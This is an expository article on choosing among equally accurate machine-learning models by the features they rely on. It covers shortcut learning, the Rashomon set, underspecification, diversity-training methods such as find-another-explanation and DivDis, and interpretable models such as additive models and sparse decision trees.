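# Human-in-the-loop model selection: choosing models by the features they rely on

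## Why test accuracy cannot tell a shortcut from the intended rule

In human-in-the-loop model selection, people inspect how each trained machine-learning model reaches its answers and choose one whose method makes sense for the task. The usual procedure instead ranks models by how often they answer correctly on examples held out from training. But two models can score the same while relying on quite different features of their input, some of which are accidents of how the data was collected. The difference shows only on inputs where the accident is absent, and these tend to turn up after one of the models is in use.

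### Ordinary model selection

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels in a set of examples. Practitioners train several kinds of model because they cannot be sure beforehand which will do best on a given problem. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) describes the standard routine, in which practitioners split the data into training, validation and test sets. They train every model on the training set and keep the one that scores best on the validation set. They leave the test set untouched until the end, because consulting it at every comparison would make it an implicit part of training. This routine is good at catching overfitting, because a model that has merely memorised its training examples does badly on the rest of the data.

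The data is normally split into training and test sets at random, so both sets come from the same source and share its peculiarities. (Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.) Lones gives the example of data collected entirely with one instrument. A model that has learned that instrument's quirks will probably fail on data from another, and a test set from the same instrument cannot reveal the fault.

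Textbooks often illustrate this with a legend about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. In the story, the network learned to recognize the weather instead, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. Lones presents the story as a legend, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects versions going back to 1992, found no primary source. The details also vary, with the network picking up on cloud in one version, time of day in another, and differences in film development in a third. The story probably grew out of a speculative question that Edward Fredkin raised at a conference in the 1960s.

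*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could score reasonably well by combining this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia.

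### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the problem with cows and camels. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone has 2,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. Every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A random split leaves 1,600 photographs for training and 400 held out, 200 of each animal. A person then has to choose between several trained models, called candidate models. One has learned an animal rule, and answers "cow" when the animal has the shape of a cow. Another has learned a background rule, and answers "cow" when the ground is green. Both classify all 400 held-out photographs correctly, and both would still score 100% on ten times as many photographs from the same places. The rules give different answers only for a cow in the desert or a camel in a meadow. Lee and colleagues point out that the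 label of a single cow in the desert would show which rule is right, but the collection contains no such photograph.

The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the collected data but not because of what the task is about. People disagree about which correlations count as spurious, since real cows do mostly live on grass. The background rule is a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and scores well until that correlation no longer holds. The animal rule is the intended rule, the one the people who set the task want the model to learn. The cow in the desert is out-of-distribution data, an input from a different source than the training data.

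Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on a similar toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so the network could have distinguished the two by shape, location or the number of white pixels. It learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes were moved around.

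Real collections usually contain a few exceptions to the pattern, but these are often not enough to expose the shortcut. Suppose that 12 of the 400 held-out photographs break the pattern, and that the learned animal rule sometimes fails on distant or half-hidden animals.

| Held-out photographs | Number | Background rule correct | Animal rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 194 | 194 | 187 |
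| Camels on sand | 194 | 194 | 186 |
| Cows on sand | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Camels on grass | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 400 | 388 (97%) | 384 (96%) |

Ordinary model selection now picks the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup of inputs where the model does worst, reverses the ranking, with 0% for the background rule and 83% for the animal rule. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, describe it as the typical score in research on spurious correlations. But someone must first suspect the background and label the photographs by it, and with six photographs in a group, one mistake changes the score by 17 points. Success against one shortcut also doesn't reliably carry over to others. Bell and colleagues found that the training method with the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with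 misleading backgrounds, came second to last on another image benchmark, NICO++.

### The Rashomon set

The collection of models that ordinary selection treats as more or less equally good has a name, the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. The definition in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) is

$$R(\mathcal{F}, f^*, \varepsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

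where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, $L$ is the loss (an average penalty for wrong answers), $f^*$ is the model in the class with the lowest loss, and $\varepsilon$ is a margin that the practitioner sets. A margin of 0.01 admits every model within one percentage point of the best accuracy, to take the example in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). The class can be narrow, such as decision trees of a fixed depth, or it can mix several kinds of model, as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) allows. Some definitions measure the loss on the training data and others on the whole distribution behind the data, the source distribution. The latter is the relevant one here, since a held-out score is an estimate of it.

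In the table above, a margin of one percentage point is barely wide enough to keep the animal rule in the set. A half-point margin would exclude it, so a person choosing among the remaining models would never see it.

By definition, the scores of models in the set differ by no more than the margin. Their individual predictions on source data may not separate them either, because two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. If each errs on a share $e$ of the inputs, they disagree on at most $2e$, so their predictions nearly coincide when $e$ is close to zero. Lee and colleagues treat this case. Their version of the set contains all functions whose loss is below a small $\varepsilon$, rather than within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss. When even the best model makes many mistakes, members of the set can disagree on many source inputs. Their average scores still stay close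 because the disagreements roughly cancel, and a correct answer counts the same whichever feature produced it.

Underspecification occurs when training and test data do not determine which of several rules a model should learn. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes it as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those their training procedure enforces. Even a simple epidemic model can be underspecified. If the transmission rate is $\beta$ and the average duration of infection is $D$, early case counts grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. A $\beta$ of 0.5 per day with a $D$ of 5 days gives 0.3, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.4 with a $D$ of 10. Early data cannot distinguish such pairs, although their forecasts diverge later. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour,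 Heller and colleagues, 2020) plots two pairs that fit the early counts identically but predict peaks of infections that differ by orders of magnitude.

### Fifty models from one recipe

In the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated that this happens in practical deep learning. They ran an existing training procedure many times, changing only small things, usually just the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. They checked that the resulting models matched on the ordinary test set, then ran stress tests, which evaluate models on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour.

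For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that was at or near the state of the art at the time, all from the same starting point. They stress-tested the copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, and on heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs. The figures below are mean accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

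| Test set | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' accuracy varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test set, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary test set did not reliably predict its accuracy on the corrupted images. Pairs of copies gave different labels to 16% of ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs.

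The seed matters, but someone choosing among these 50 models would have had little to gain. On pixelated images, the range within two standard deviations of the mean is roughly 15% to 25%, so even a very good model is far below its ordinary 76%. On ObjectNet, the models hardly differ in accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of near-optimal models.

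Their language experiments come closer to shortcuts in the strict sense. They pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times from different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did this about equally well, with correlations to human ratings between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test measured, for a range of professions, whether a model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation across professions between this gender preference and the actual share of women in the job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. On a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Accuracy was only weakly correlated with reliance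 on gender, so here a person could have picked a less stereotyped model with almost no loss of accuracy.

The medical results are mixed. Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar camera than on the ordinary test set. Among ten skin-condition models, most of the variation between skin types was compatible with sampling noise. Skin type IV was the exception, a finding D'Amour and colleagues treat as exploratory. They also compared 15 models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. When they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not needed for the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between models. The changes had very different effects on two models that differed only in their random seed, and one of the two relied far more on hospital routine. In a further preliminary test, a model trained without any timestamps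 matched the others on ordinary test data.

D'Amour and colleagues call a second kind of failure structural. Some skin-cancer classifiers, for example, have relied on the surgical ink that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink can reflect a doctor's knowledge that is not otherwise in the image, so a model has to use it to get the best possible score, and the intended rule scores lower. Two models trained identically should then share the defect. In the underspecified case, by contrast, the intended rule can tie for the best score, but the score gives no reason to prefer it.

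### The proposal in four steps

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that somebody has to supply a further criterion for choosing among models with similar test accuracy. Averaging all the models is not a safe substitute, because some of them generalise poorly. They name explanations as one promising form of criterion, citing work by Ross and colleagues in 2017 on models that are right for the right reasons. That work is an early statement of the idea behind human-in-the-loop model selection, a procedure with four steps, each with its own assumptions.

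1. Produce several candidates with nearly equal scores. At least one has to follow the intended rule, or something close to it. Plain retraining may not deliver one, because ordinary training tends towards the simplest predictive feature, and Lee and colleagues note that every member of a group of retrained models can share this bias. If the shortcut scores higher than the intended rule, as with the surgical ink, the margin $\varepsilon$ also has to be wide enough to let the intended rule in.

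2. Expose what each candidate relies on. An attribution map, for instance, gives every part of a photograph a score for how much it affected the output, so a person can look whether the high scores fall on the cow or on the grass. Lee and colleagues suggest exactly this as one way of choosing between their models. It works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what the model relies on. An explanation can also be merely plausible, in that it looks sensible to a person, and nothing guarantees that the two go together.

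3. Judge it. A person gives a verdict that the candidate does or does not rely on acceptable features, which presupposes that people recognise a shortcut when they have one in front of them. Grass is easy. Geirhos and colleagues mention networks that use high-frequency patterns almost invisible to the human eye, and they add that in medicine one may want a model to improve on human judgement, in which case an unfamiliar feature is not necessarily a bad one. The relevant knowledge can also lie outside the data altogether, as it did when a pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of low risk.

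4. Choose a model. The verdicts, possibly from several people who disagree, have to yield a single pick. This assumes that a favourable verdict predicts good behaviour on out-of-distribution data, and arguably also that it does so better than cheaper evidence. If photographs of cows in the desert are available, one can simply label a few and score the candidates on them. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels as their default for choosing between two models, and in some experiments one was enough. Inspection by a person is most attractive where nobody can supply labels from the new setting. It can then work from the labelled data already in hand.

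## Training candidates that are accurate for different reasons

The easiest way to get several candidates is to train the same network again with a new random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of BERT this way, and the copies differed in how much they relied on gender. On some other tasks, every copy learns the same shortcut, so comparing them is pointless.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to produce models that rely on the simplest predictive features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by how few linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. One piece is enough if all positive examples have high values and all negative ones have low values, but the boundary needs four if the classes alternate in five bands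 along the feature.

To find out which features a network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature across the test examples so that it no longer predicted the label. If performance drops to chance, the network depends on that feature, and if performance doesn't change, the network ignores it. In one experiment, the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature, and shuffling the other 249 made no difference. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks given the same amount of data learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

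The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues stacked handwritten digits from MNIST on small photographs from CIFAR-10. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time when it had only the photographs.

In these experiments the simple feature predicted the label as well as the complex ones did. Shah and colleagues also tried a simple feature that predicted the label only 95% of the time alongside complex features that predicted it perfectly. Ordinary model selection would have picked a network that used the complex features, but a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings produced none. The best networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%. Ensembles of independently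 trained networks had the same bias.

Yunis's (2026) doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, gives an intuitive explanation of why a network that has learned one useful feature may not learn a second. Training changes a network in response to its errors, so an example that the network already classifies well contributes almost nothing to further changes. If the network can classify photos of cows correctly from the grass, there is little pressure for it to learn to recognize the cow itself.

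Shah and colleagues built their datasets to separate simple features sharply from complex ones, and they only conjecture that the extreme form of the bias is common elsewhere. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence from more ordinary images. Models trained on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a small set of everyday photographs, depended on a low-dimensional projection of their input. This suggests that the models leave much of the available information unused, though the few directions they do use need not be shortcuts.

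### Find-another-explanation

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed training a series of models and penalising each new one for relying on the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones. They call this method find-another-explanation.

It uses input gradients, which measure how much a model's output would change if one part of the input, such as a pixel, changed slightly. These go into a loss with three parts:

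$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{regular}}$$

Here $n$ runs over the training examples, $k$ over the classes and $d$ over the parts of the input. The true labels are $y$, the predicted probabilities $\hat{y}$ and the network's weights $\theta$. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term contains the mask $A$, a table of zeros and ones with an entry for every pixel of every training image. This term penalizes the model for being sensitive to a pixel only where the pixel's entry is 1.

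An expert who already knows the shortcut can fill in the mask by hand. Find-another-explanation is for cases where nobody does, and it builds the mask automatically:

1. Train a first model with a mask of zeros, which amounts to ordinary training.
2. Compute its input gradients on the whole training set, and mark every entry whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest. Ross and colleagues often used 0.67, which marked 2% to 5% of the entries.
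3. Train a second model with this mask, so that the penalty pushes it off the marked inputs.
4. Add the second model's large gradients to the mask, keep the old marks, and train a third model. Continue in this way.
5. Stop when accuracy falls, or when the explanations no longer change unless $\lambda_1$ goes up a great deal.
6. Give the resulting models to a domain expert for "inspection and selection".

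The penalty's strength, $\lambda_1$, is hard to tune in the usual way, on validation data, because that data contains the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two parts of the loss are about the same size. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference to accuracy.

Ross and colleagues first tried the method on toy images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corners always had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class neither was true, so a model could use either rule. Ordinary training learned the corner rule on every restart. The second model in the series used the top row instead. The third had noisy explanations and low accuracy, as expected with only two rules to find. However, they had to raise $\lambda_1$ from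 a thousand to a million to get these results, and they warn that accuracy may be misleading under such a heavy penalty.

The second test, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. The network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test images. Without the squares, the same network scored 98% in training and 96% on test images, so the shortcut raised the training score. Find-another-explanation needed only one extra round to return to the 96% baseline. But some of the models in the last round used the squares again, so later models in the series are not always better.

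A third dataset combined tumour measurements with four irrelevant flower measurements that also predicted the label. The first model relied heavily on the flower measurements, and its average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when Ross and colleagues removed them from the test data. Later models did worse in training but better on the test data without the flower measurements. As with the cows and camels, a narrow accuracy margin could therefore exclude the models that rely less on irrelevant features.

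The newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity had no planted shortcut. The words that mattered most changed from model to model but remained mostly sensible, and test accuracy was unstable. An expert would have had several reasonable-looking lists of words and little basis for choosing among them.

The 2017 paper treats the stopping rule as a sign that the series has covered all the possible models. In his master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) says only that the series may have done so, and gives a counterexample. Suppose that each input has two coordinates, both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either coordinate is enough to classify perfectly, so the method should find two models. But the first model typically uses both coordinates. Its gradients are large for both, so the mask immediately covers both,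 and the second model gets a uniform penalty that favours neither. Ross solves this by training the models together and penalising each pair for having input gradients that point in the same or opposite directions. In his example, this produced two models, one for each coordinate.

### DivDis, first stage

Find-another-explanation compares models by the inputs they are sensitive to, whereas Lee and colleagues compare them by their predictions in the setting where the chosen model will be used. Their method, Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis), needs unlabelled inputs from that setting, called target data, in addition to the usual labelled source data. In the cows and camels example, the target data would be photographs that include some cows on sand, but nobody would have to label the photographs.

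DivDis trains a single network with several output layers, called heads, and each head is a candidate. All heads have to classify the source data correctly. On the target data, training pushes them towards predictions that are statistically independent of each other. Simply requiring them to disagree would not work, because a head could then give the opposite answer to another head every time while relying on exactly the same feature. Lee and colleagues therefore minimise the mutual information between each pair of heads:

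$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_i)\,p(\hat{y}_j)\big)$$

The right-hand side measures how far the joint distribution of the two predictions is from what it would be if they were independent. Suppose the target photographs are split evenly between cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If one head predicts from the animal and the other from the background, each of the four combinations of predictions occurs a quarter of the time. The predictions are then independent, so their mutual information is zero. Two identical heads have a mutual information of log 2, about 0.69, and so do two heads that always disagree.

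The full loss adds this term to each head's ordinary classification loss. Another, optional term keeps the proportion of each class in a head's target predictions close to an expected value, which prevents the head from, for example, labelling every target photograph a cow. On a two-dimensional toy problem, both heads first learned nearly the same function and then came to rely on different features.

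### DivDis, second stage

The second stage picks one head. By default, Lee and colleagues have someone label the target inputs on which the heads disagree most, then choose the head with the most correct answers. Labelling a random sample also works but takes more labels. In the third method, a person compares Grad-CAM maps of the source data, which highlight the image regions relevant to each head.

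Lee and colleagues derive how many random labels are enough to find the best of $N$ heads with probability $1-\delta$, if its error rate is lower than the runner-up's by $\Delta$:

$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

Choosing between two heads whose error rates differ by 50 percentage points takes 36 labels for 95% confidence. Choosing among twenty heads with the same gap takes 54. Extra heads therefore require few additional labels, whereas a person who compares maps has to look at every head.

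The main results come from a harder version of Waterbirds. The original contains waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, with a minority on the wrong background. Lee and colleagues removed that minority from the training data, so the background predicted the label perfectly, but they still gave the heads unlabelled target photographs in which the background did not always match the label.

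| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two independently trained models, combined | 34.8% |
| Two independently trained models, one chosen as in DivDis | 36.0% |
| Group DRO, a training method that focuses on the worst group | 47.1% |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4% |

The second row is the most informative for model selection. Its method uses the same selection procedure as DivDis but gains almost nothing, because neither of the independently trained models was sound. (Random guessing gives 50%.) Group DRO's training data contained no exceptions to learn from.

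On this dataset and a similar one made from celebrity portraits, DivDis with 4 target labels had better worst-group accuracy than two other methods with 128 labels. One added the labelled examples to the training data, and the other used them to refit the network's last layer. Neither used the unlabelled target data, so the comparison shows what DivDis gains from labelled and unlabelled target data together.

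On the original Waterbirds, DivDis has an advantage only when practitioners tune the methods without knowledge of the shortcut. When Lee and colleagues tuned for average accuracy, DivDis reached 81.0% on the worst group, compared with 62.5% for the best alternative, JTT, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong. When they tuned for worst-group accuracy, which requires background labels, JTT scored 86.7% and DivDis 85.6%.

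DivDis can also do worse than ordinary training. Lee and colleagues tested four pairs of attributes in the celebrity portraits, each perfectly correlated in the training data, and DivDis beat the other methods on three. In the fourth, the task was to recognise wavy hair, and the misleading attribute was high cheekbones. DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 67.1%, against 71.9% for ordinary training and 83.7% for Group DRO.

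DivDis gave smaller gains on medical images. On tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital, it was 90.4% accurate, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues also tested it on detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, where models can rely on the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Lee and colleagues had balanced the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which is possible only for someone who already suspects that models rely on drains.

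### Selection by people has not been tested

Neither method's last step has been tested with real users. Ross and colleagues report no experiment in which an expert chose between the models. Ross's thesis includes a study with human subjects, but it tested whether people found a network's errors on deliberately altered images reasonable.

Lee and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps for seven of the images that combine a digit with a photograph. The maps highlight the digit for one head and the photograph for the other. They conclude that a person who knows the photograph is what matters could pick the right head from a single image. That is plausible for these images, but they are an easy case because the two features sit in separate halves. A map would be less help if the shortcut were, for example, the colour of the cow.

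All the accuracy figures for DivDis come from using labels to choose a head. Lee and colleagues point out that a head performs the same however someone chooses it. The figures therefore indicate what a person would gain by choosing the right head, but not how often people would choose it.

DivDis already needs inputs from the new setting, so inspection is mainly useful where those inputs are hard to label, perhaps because labeling them requires a biopsy or years of follow-up.

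### Pools without a sound model

DivDis cannot run without unlabelled target data. Yunis objects to methods of this kind on these grounds, because developers may not know the test distribution in advance. The target data must also contain enough examples that break the spurious correlation. If 90% of the target photographs showed cows on grass or camels on sand, the animal and background rules would agree 90% of the time, and their mutual information would be about 0.37 rather than zero. Training would then push the heads away from the two rules a person would want to compare.

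Another problem is that the training data can support more predictive rules than the model has heads. Lee and colleagues tested this on collages of four small images, where each image alone predicted the label perfectly in training. For each part of the collage, they recorded the accuracy of the candidate that used that part best. They compared DivDis with a method by Teney and colleagues that trains separate models to have different input gradients.

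| Part of the collage | Upper bound | DivDis, 2 heads | DivDis, 4 heads | Teney and colleagues, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| House number | 89.7% | 66.5% | 75.1% | 72.1% |
| Item of clothing | 77.4% | 62.5% | 66.1% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR photograph | 68.7% | 51.5% | 53.4% | 58.4% |

DivDis did better with four heads than with two, but even with one head per rule, it hardly learned to use the photograph. If the photograph were the intended feature, the best of the four heads a person could choose from would be barely above chance. The method by Teney and colleagues did somewhat better on the photograph at this resolution, but when Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, that method learned only the digit.

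In practice, nobody would know that the pool was this bad. Ross and colleagues write that, given enough models, "hopefully at least one is right for the right reasons", but neither method guarantees this. A person who inspects the candidates must therefore be able to reject all of them. Selection by labels has no built-in way to do this, because it always returns the highest-scoring head.

Candidates can also differ in ways that a person can't interpret. When Lee and colleagues trained twenty heads on their two-dimensional problem, the heads covered the whole range of straight boundaries consistent with the data. Two of those boundaries each use one coordinate, and the rest mix both. On real images, a person might find such mixtures hard to tell apart, let alone judge.

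### Diverse training in 2026

Yunis encountered a more extreme version of this problem. He trains a network, finds the three strongest input directions in each of its weight matrices, and then trains a new network that cannot use them. After each round he forbids three more directions. Unlike DivDis, his method needs no target data.

He tested it on the combined digits and photographs of Shah and colleagues. In the first round, swapping the digits between the classes made the network wrong nearly every time, and swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors on more than half of the images, showing that these networks relied on the photographs. These networks also made more errors on ordinary held-out images, so the usual selection by score would discard them.

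The method failed on larger image networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ten networks and measured how useful their combined internal features were for classifying out-of-distribution images. His method reached 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for ten networks that differed only in their random starting points. He suspects that the new networks learned the same features in a rearranged form, which satisfied the constraint on the weights without changing what the networks responded to. Directly penalising similarity between the networks' internal features worked substantially better on images. In language models, neither this penalty nor three other ways of encouraging diversity clearly improved on independent training.

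Yunis concludes that simplicity bias has no general solution yet, and that developers of large language models mostly rely on larger and more varied training data. His ensembles combine the features of all their members, so even his successful results do not show that any one member is a good choice. The same is true of the results of Morwani and colleagues, who trained successive models on features that earlier ones had not used and found them more robust to random noise.

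The difficulty lies partly in the data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies a related approach that looks for features that predict the label equally well across several environments. If the spurious correlation is the same in every environment, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify those features. Diverse training has to produce a model that follows the intended rule, but a person can identify that rule afterwards. There is no practical way to check that a pool of neural networks covers the Rashomon set, although a computer can list the whole set for some much smaller models.

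## Choosing among models small enough to read in full

A person who inspects a neural network needs a separate explanation of it, and that explanation may be wrong. Some models are small enough to read in full, so the explanation is faithful by construction. One kind is the sparse decision tree, which asks a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 65, and gives an answer at the end of each branch. Another is the generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one contribution per variable:

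$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that anyone can plot, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. For a yes-or-no outcome, $g$ converts the probability of a yes, $E[y]$, into log-odds, and the sum equals those log-odds.

### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a project at several American institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset versus 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each variable a single weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression, for reasons described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

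Another method in the project produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive.

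The researchers were sure the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed it, for example by retraining without the asthma variable, but they worried about similar patterns nobody had noticed. Perhaps pregnant women had also received especially aggressive treatment. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but in that model they could find the weight and change it.

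Held-out accuracy could not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics in the held-out data had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk was right about them. The labels recorded who died after treatment, but an admission decision depends on who would die without it. Collecting that data would require withholding care, which would be unethical. Relying on the asthma pattern is a structural failure in D'Amour and colleagues' sense because it improves a model's score, as does relying on surgical ink in skin-cancer photographs.

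Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the project, with 46 variables and ten terms that each combine two variables. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and two ensembles of decision trees (0.846 and 0.849). The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original study had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted further investigation before changing the model.

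Reading the curves also showed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the hospitals had entered normal rates as zero.

A user can repair the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it doesn't bias the predictions overall, because each term averages zero across the training patients. Redrawing it requires an expert to decide how much asthma should raise the risk, because that can't be learned from this data. Caruana and colleagues describe these repairs as possible but report no trial of a repaired model on patients.

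In a 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana added that the unrepaired model would be good for health insurers. An insurer presumably wants to know what happens to patients under the usual care, so the asthma term is correct for that use. He also advised keeping questionable variables in the model, probably because, as the 2015 paper explains, removing a variable and retraining changes the curves of variables correlated with it. Without the asthma variable, part of its effect could move to wheezing, where a doctor might not recognise it.

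### Listing every good tree

Caruana and colleagues edited a single model. The alternative is to search the Rashomon set for a better one, and for sparse decision trees a computer can list the whole set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to do this. TreeFARMS scores a tree by the share of training examples it misclassifies plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf, or end of a branch. The set contains every tree whose score is at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the lowest score.

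Ten yes-or-no variables and at most four questions in a row allow more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ possible trees. TreeFARMS avoids building most of them. It first finds the best tree, which fixes the threshold, and then grows trees branch by branch. For each unfinished tree, it calculates the score the tree would have if all its unfinished branches were perfect. If even that score is over the threshold, the program discards the tree and every tree that could grow from it.

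Suppose the best score is 0.30, the margin is 5% and each leaf adds 0.01 to a tree's score. The threshold is then 0.315. If an unfinished tree has four leaves and its finished branches already misclassify 28% of the data, it scores at least 0.28 + 0.04 = 0.32, so it can be ruled out. A tighter version of the test also counts unavoidable errors, which occur when people with identical values on every variable have different outcomes.

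The resulting sets can still be enormous. COMPAS is a dataset of 6,907 criminal defendants in Florida, often used to predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years. With a penalty of 0.005 per leaf and a margin of 15%, Xin and colleagues found $10^{12}$ trees for this dataset. That margin is generous. If the best score were 0.34, a tree the same size as the best one could have an error rate five percentage points higher and still belong to the set.

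A complete list of the trees within the margin can show that none of them relies on acceptable features. Training a diverse set of neural networks can't show this, because even if four networks all rely on unacceptable features, a fifth might not. The list covers only trees built from yes-or-no questions that somebody defined beforehand, so a different cut-off for age could add new trees. A computer can also find the minimum and maximum extent to which any good tree relies on a given variable. If even the minimum is high, choosing a different tree won't avoid that variable.

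### Removing a jump in a curve

Additive models have no such list, because a curve can change by any tiny amount. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, therefore approximate the set. They divide each variable into intervals and make its curve a staircase. With the intervals fixed, a model is just a list of step heights $\omega$, and the good models form a convex region. Zhong and colleagues fit an ellipsoid inside this region:

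$$(\omega - \omega_c)^T Q\, (\omega - \omega_c) \le 1$$

Here $\omega_c$ is the centre and $Q$ determines the ellipsoid's shape. The program starts with an estimate based on how sharply the loss rises around the best model. It then makes the ellipsoid as large as possible, with a penalty when models sampled from it fall outside the true set. This took between 12 seconds and about seven minutes on four datasets.

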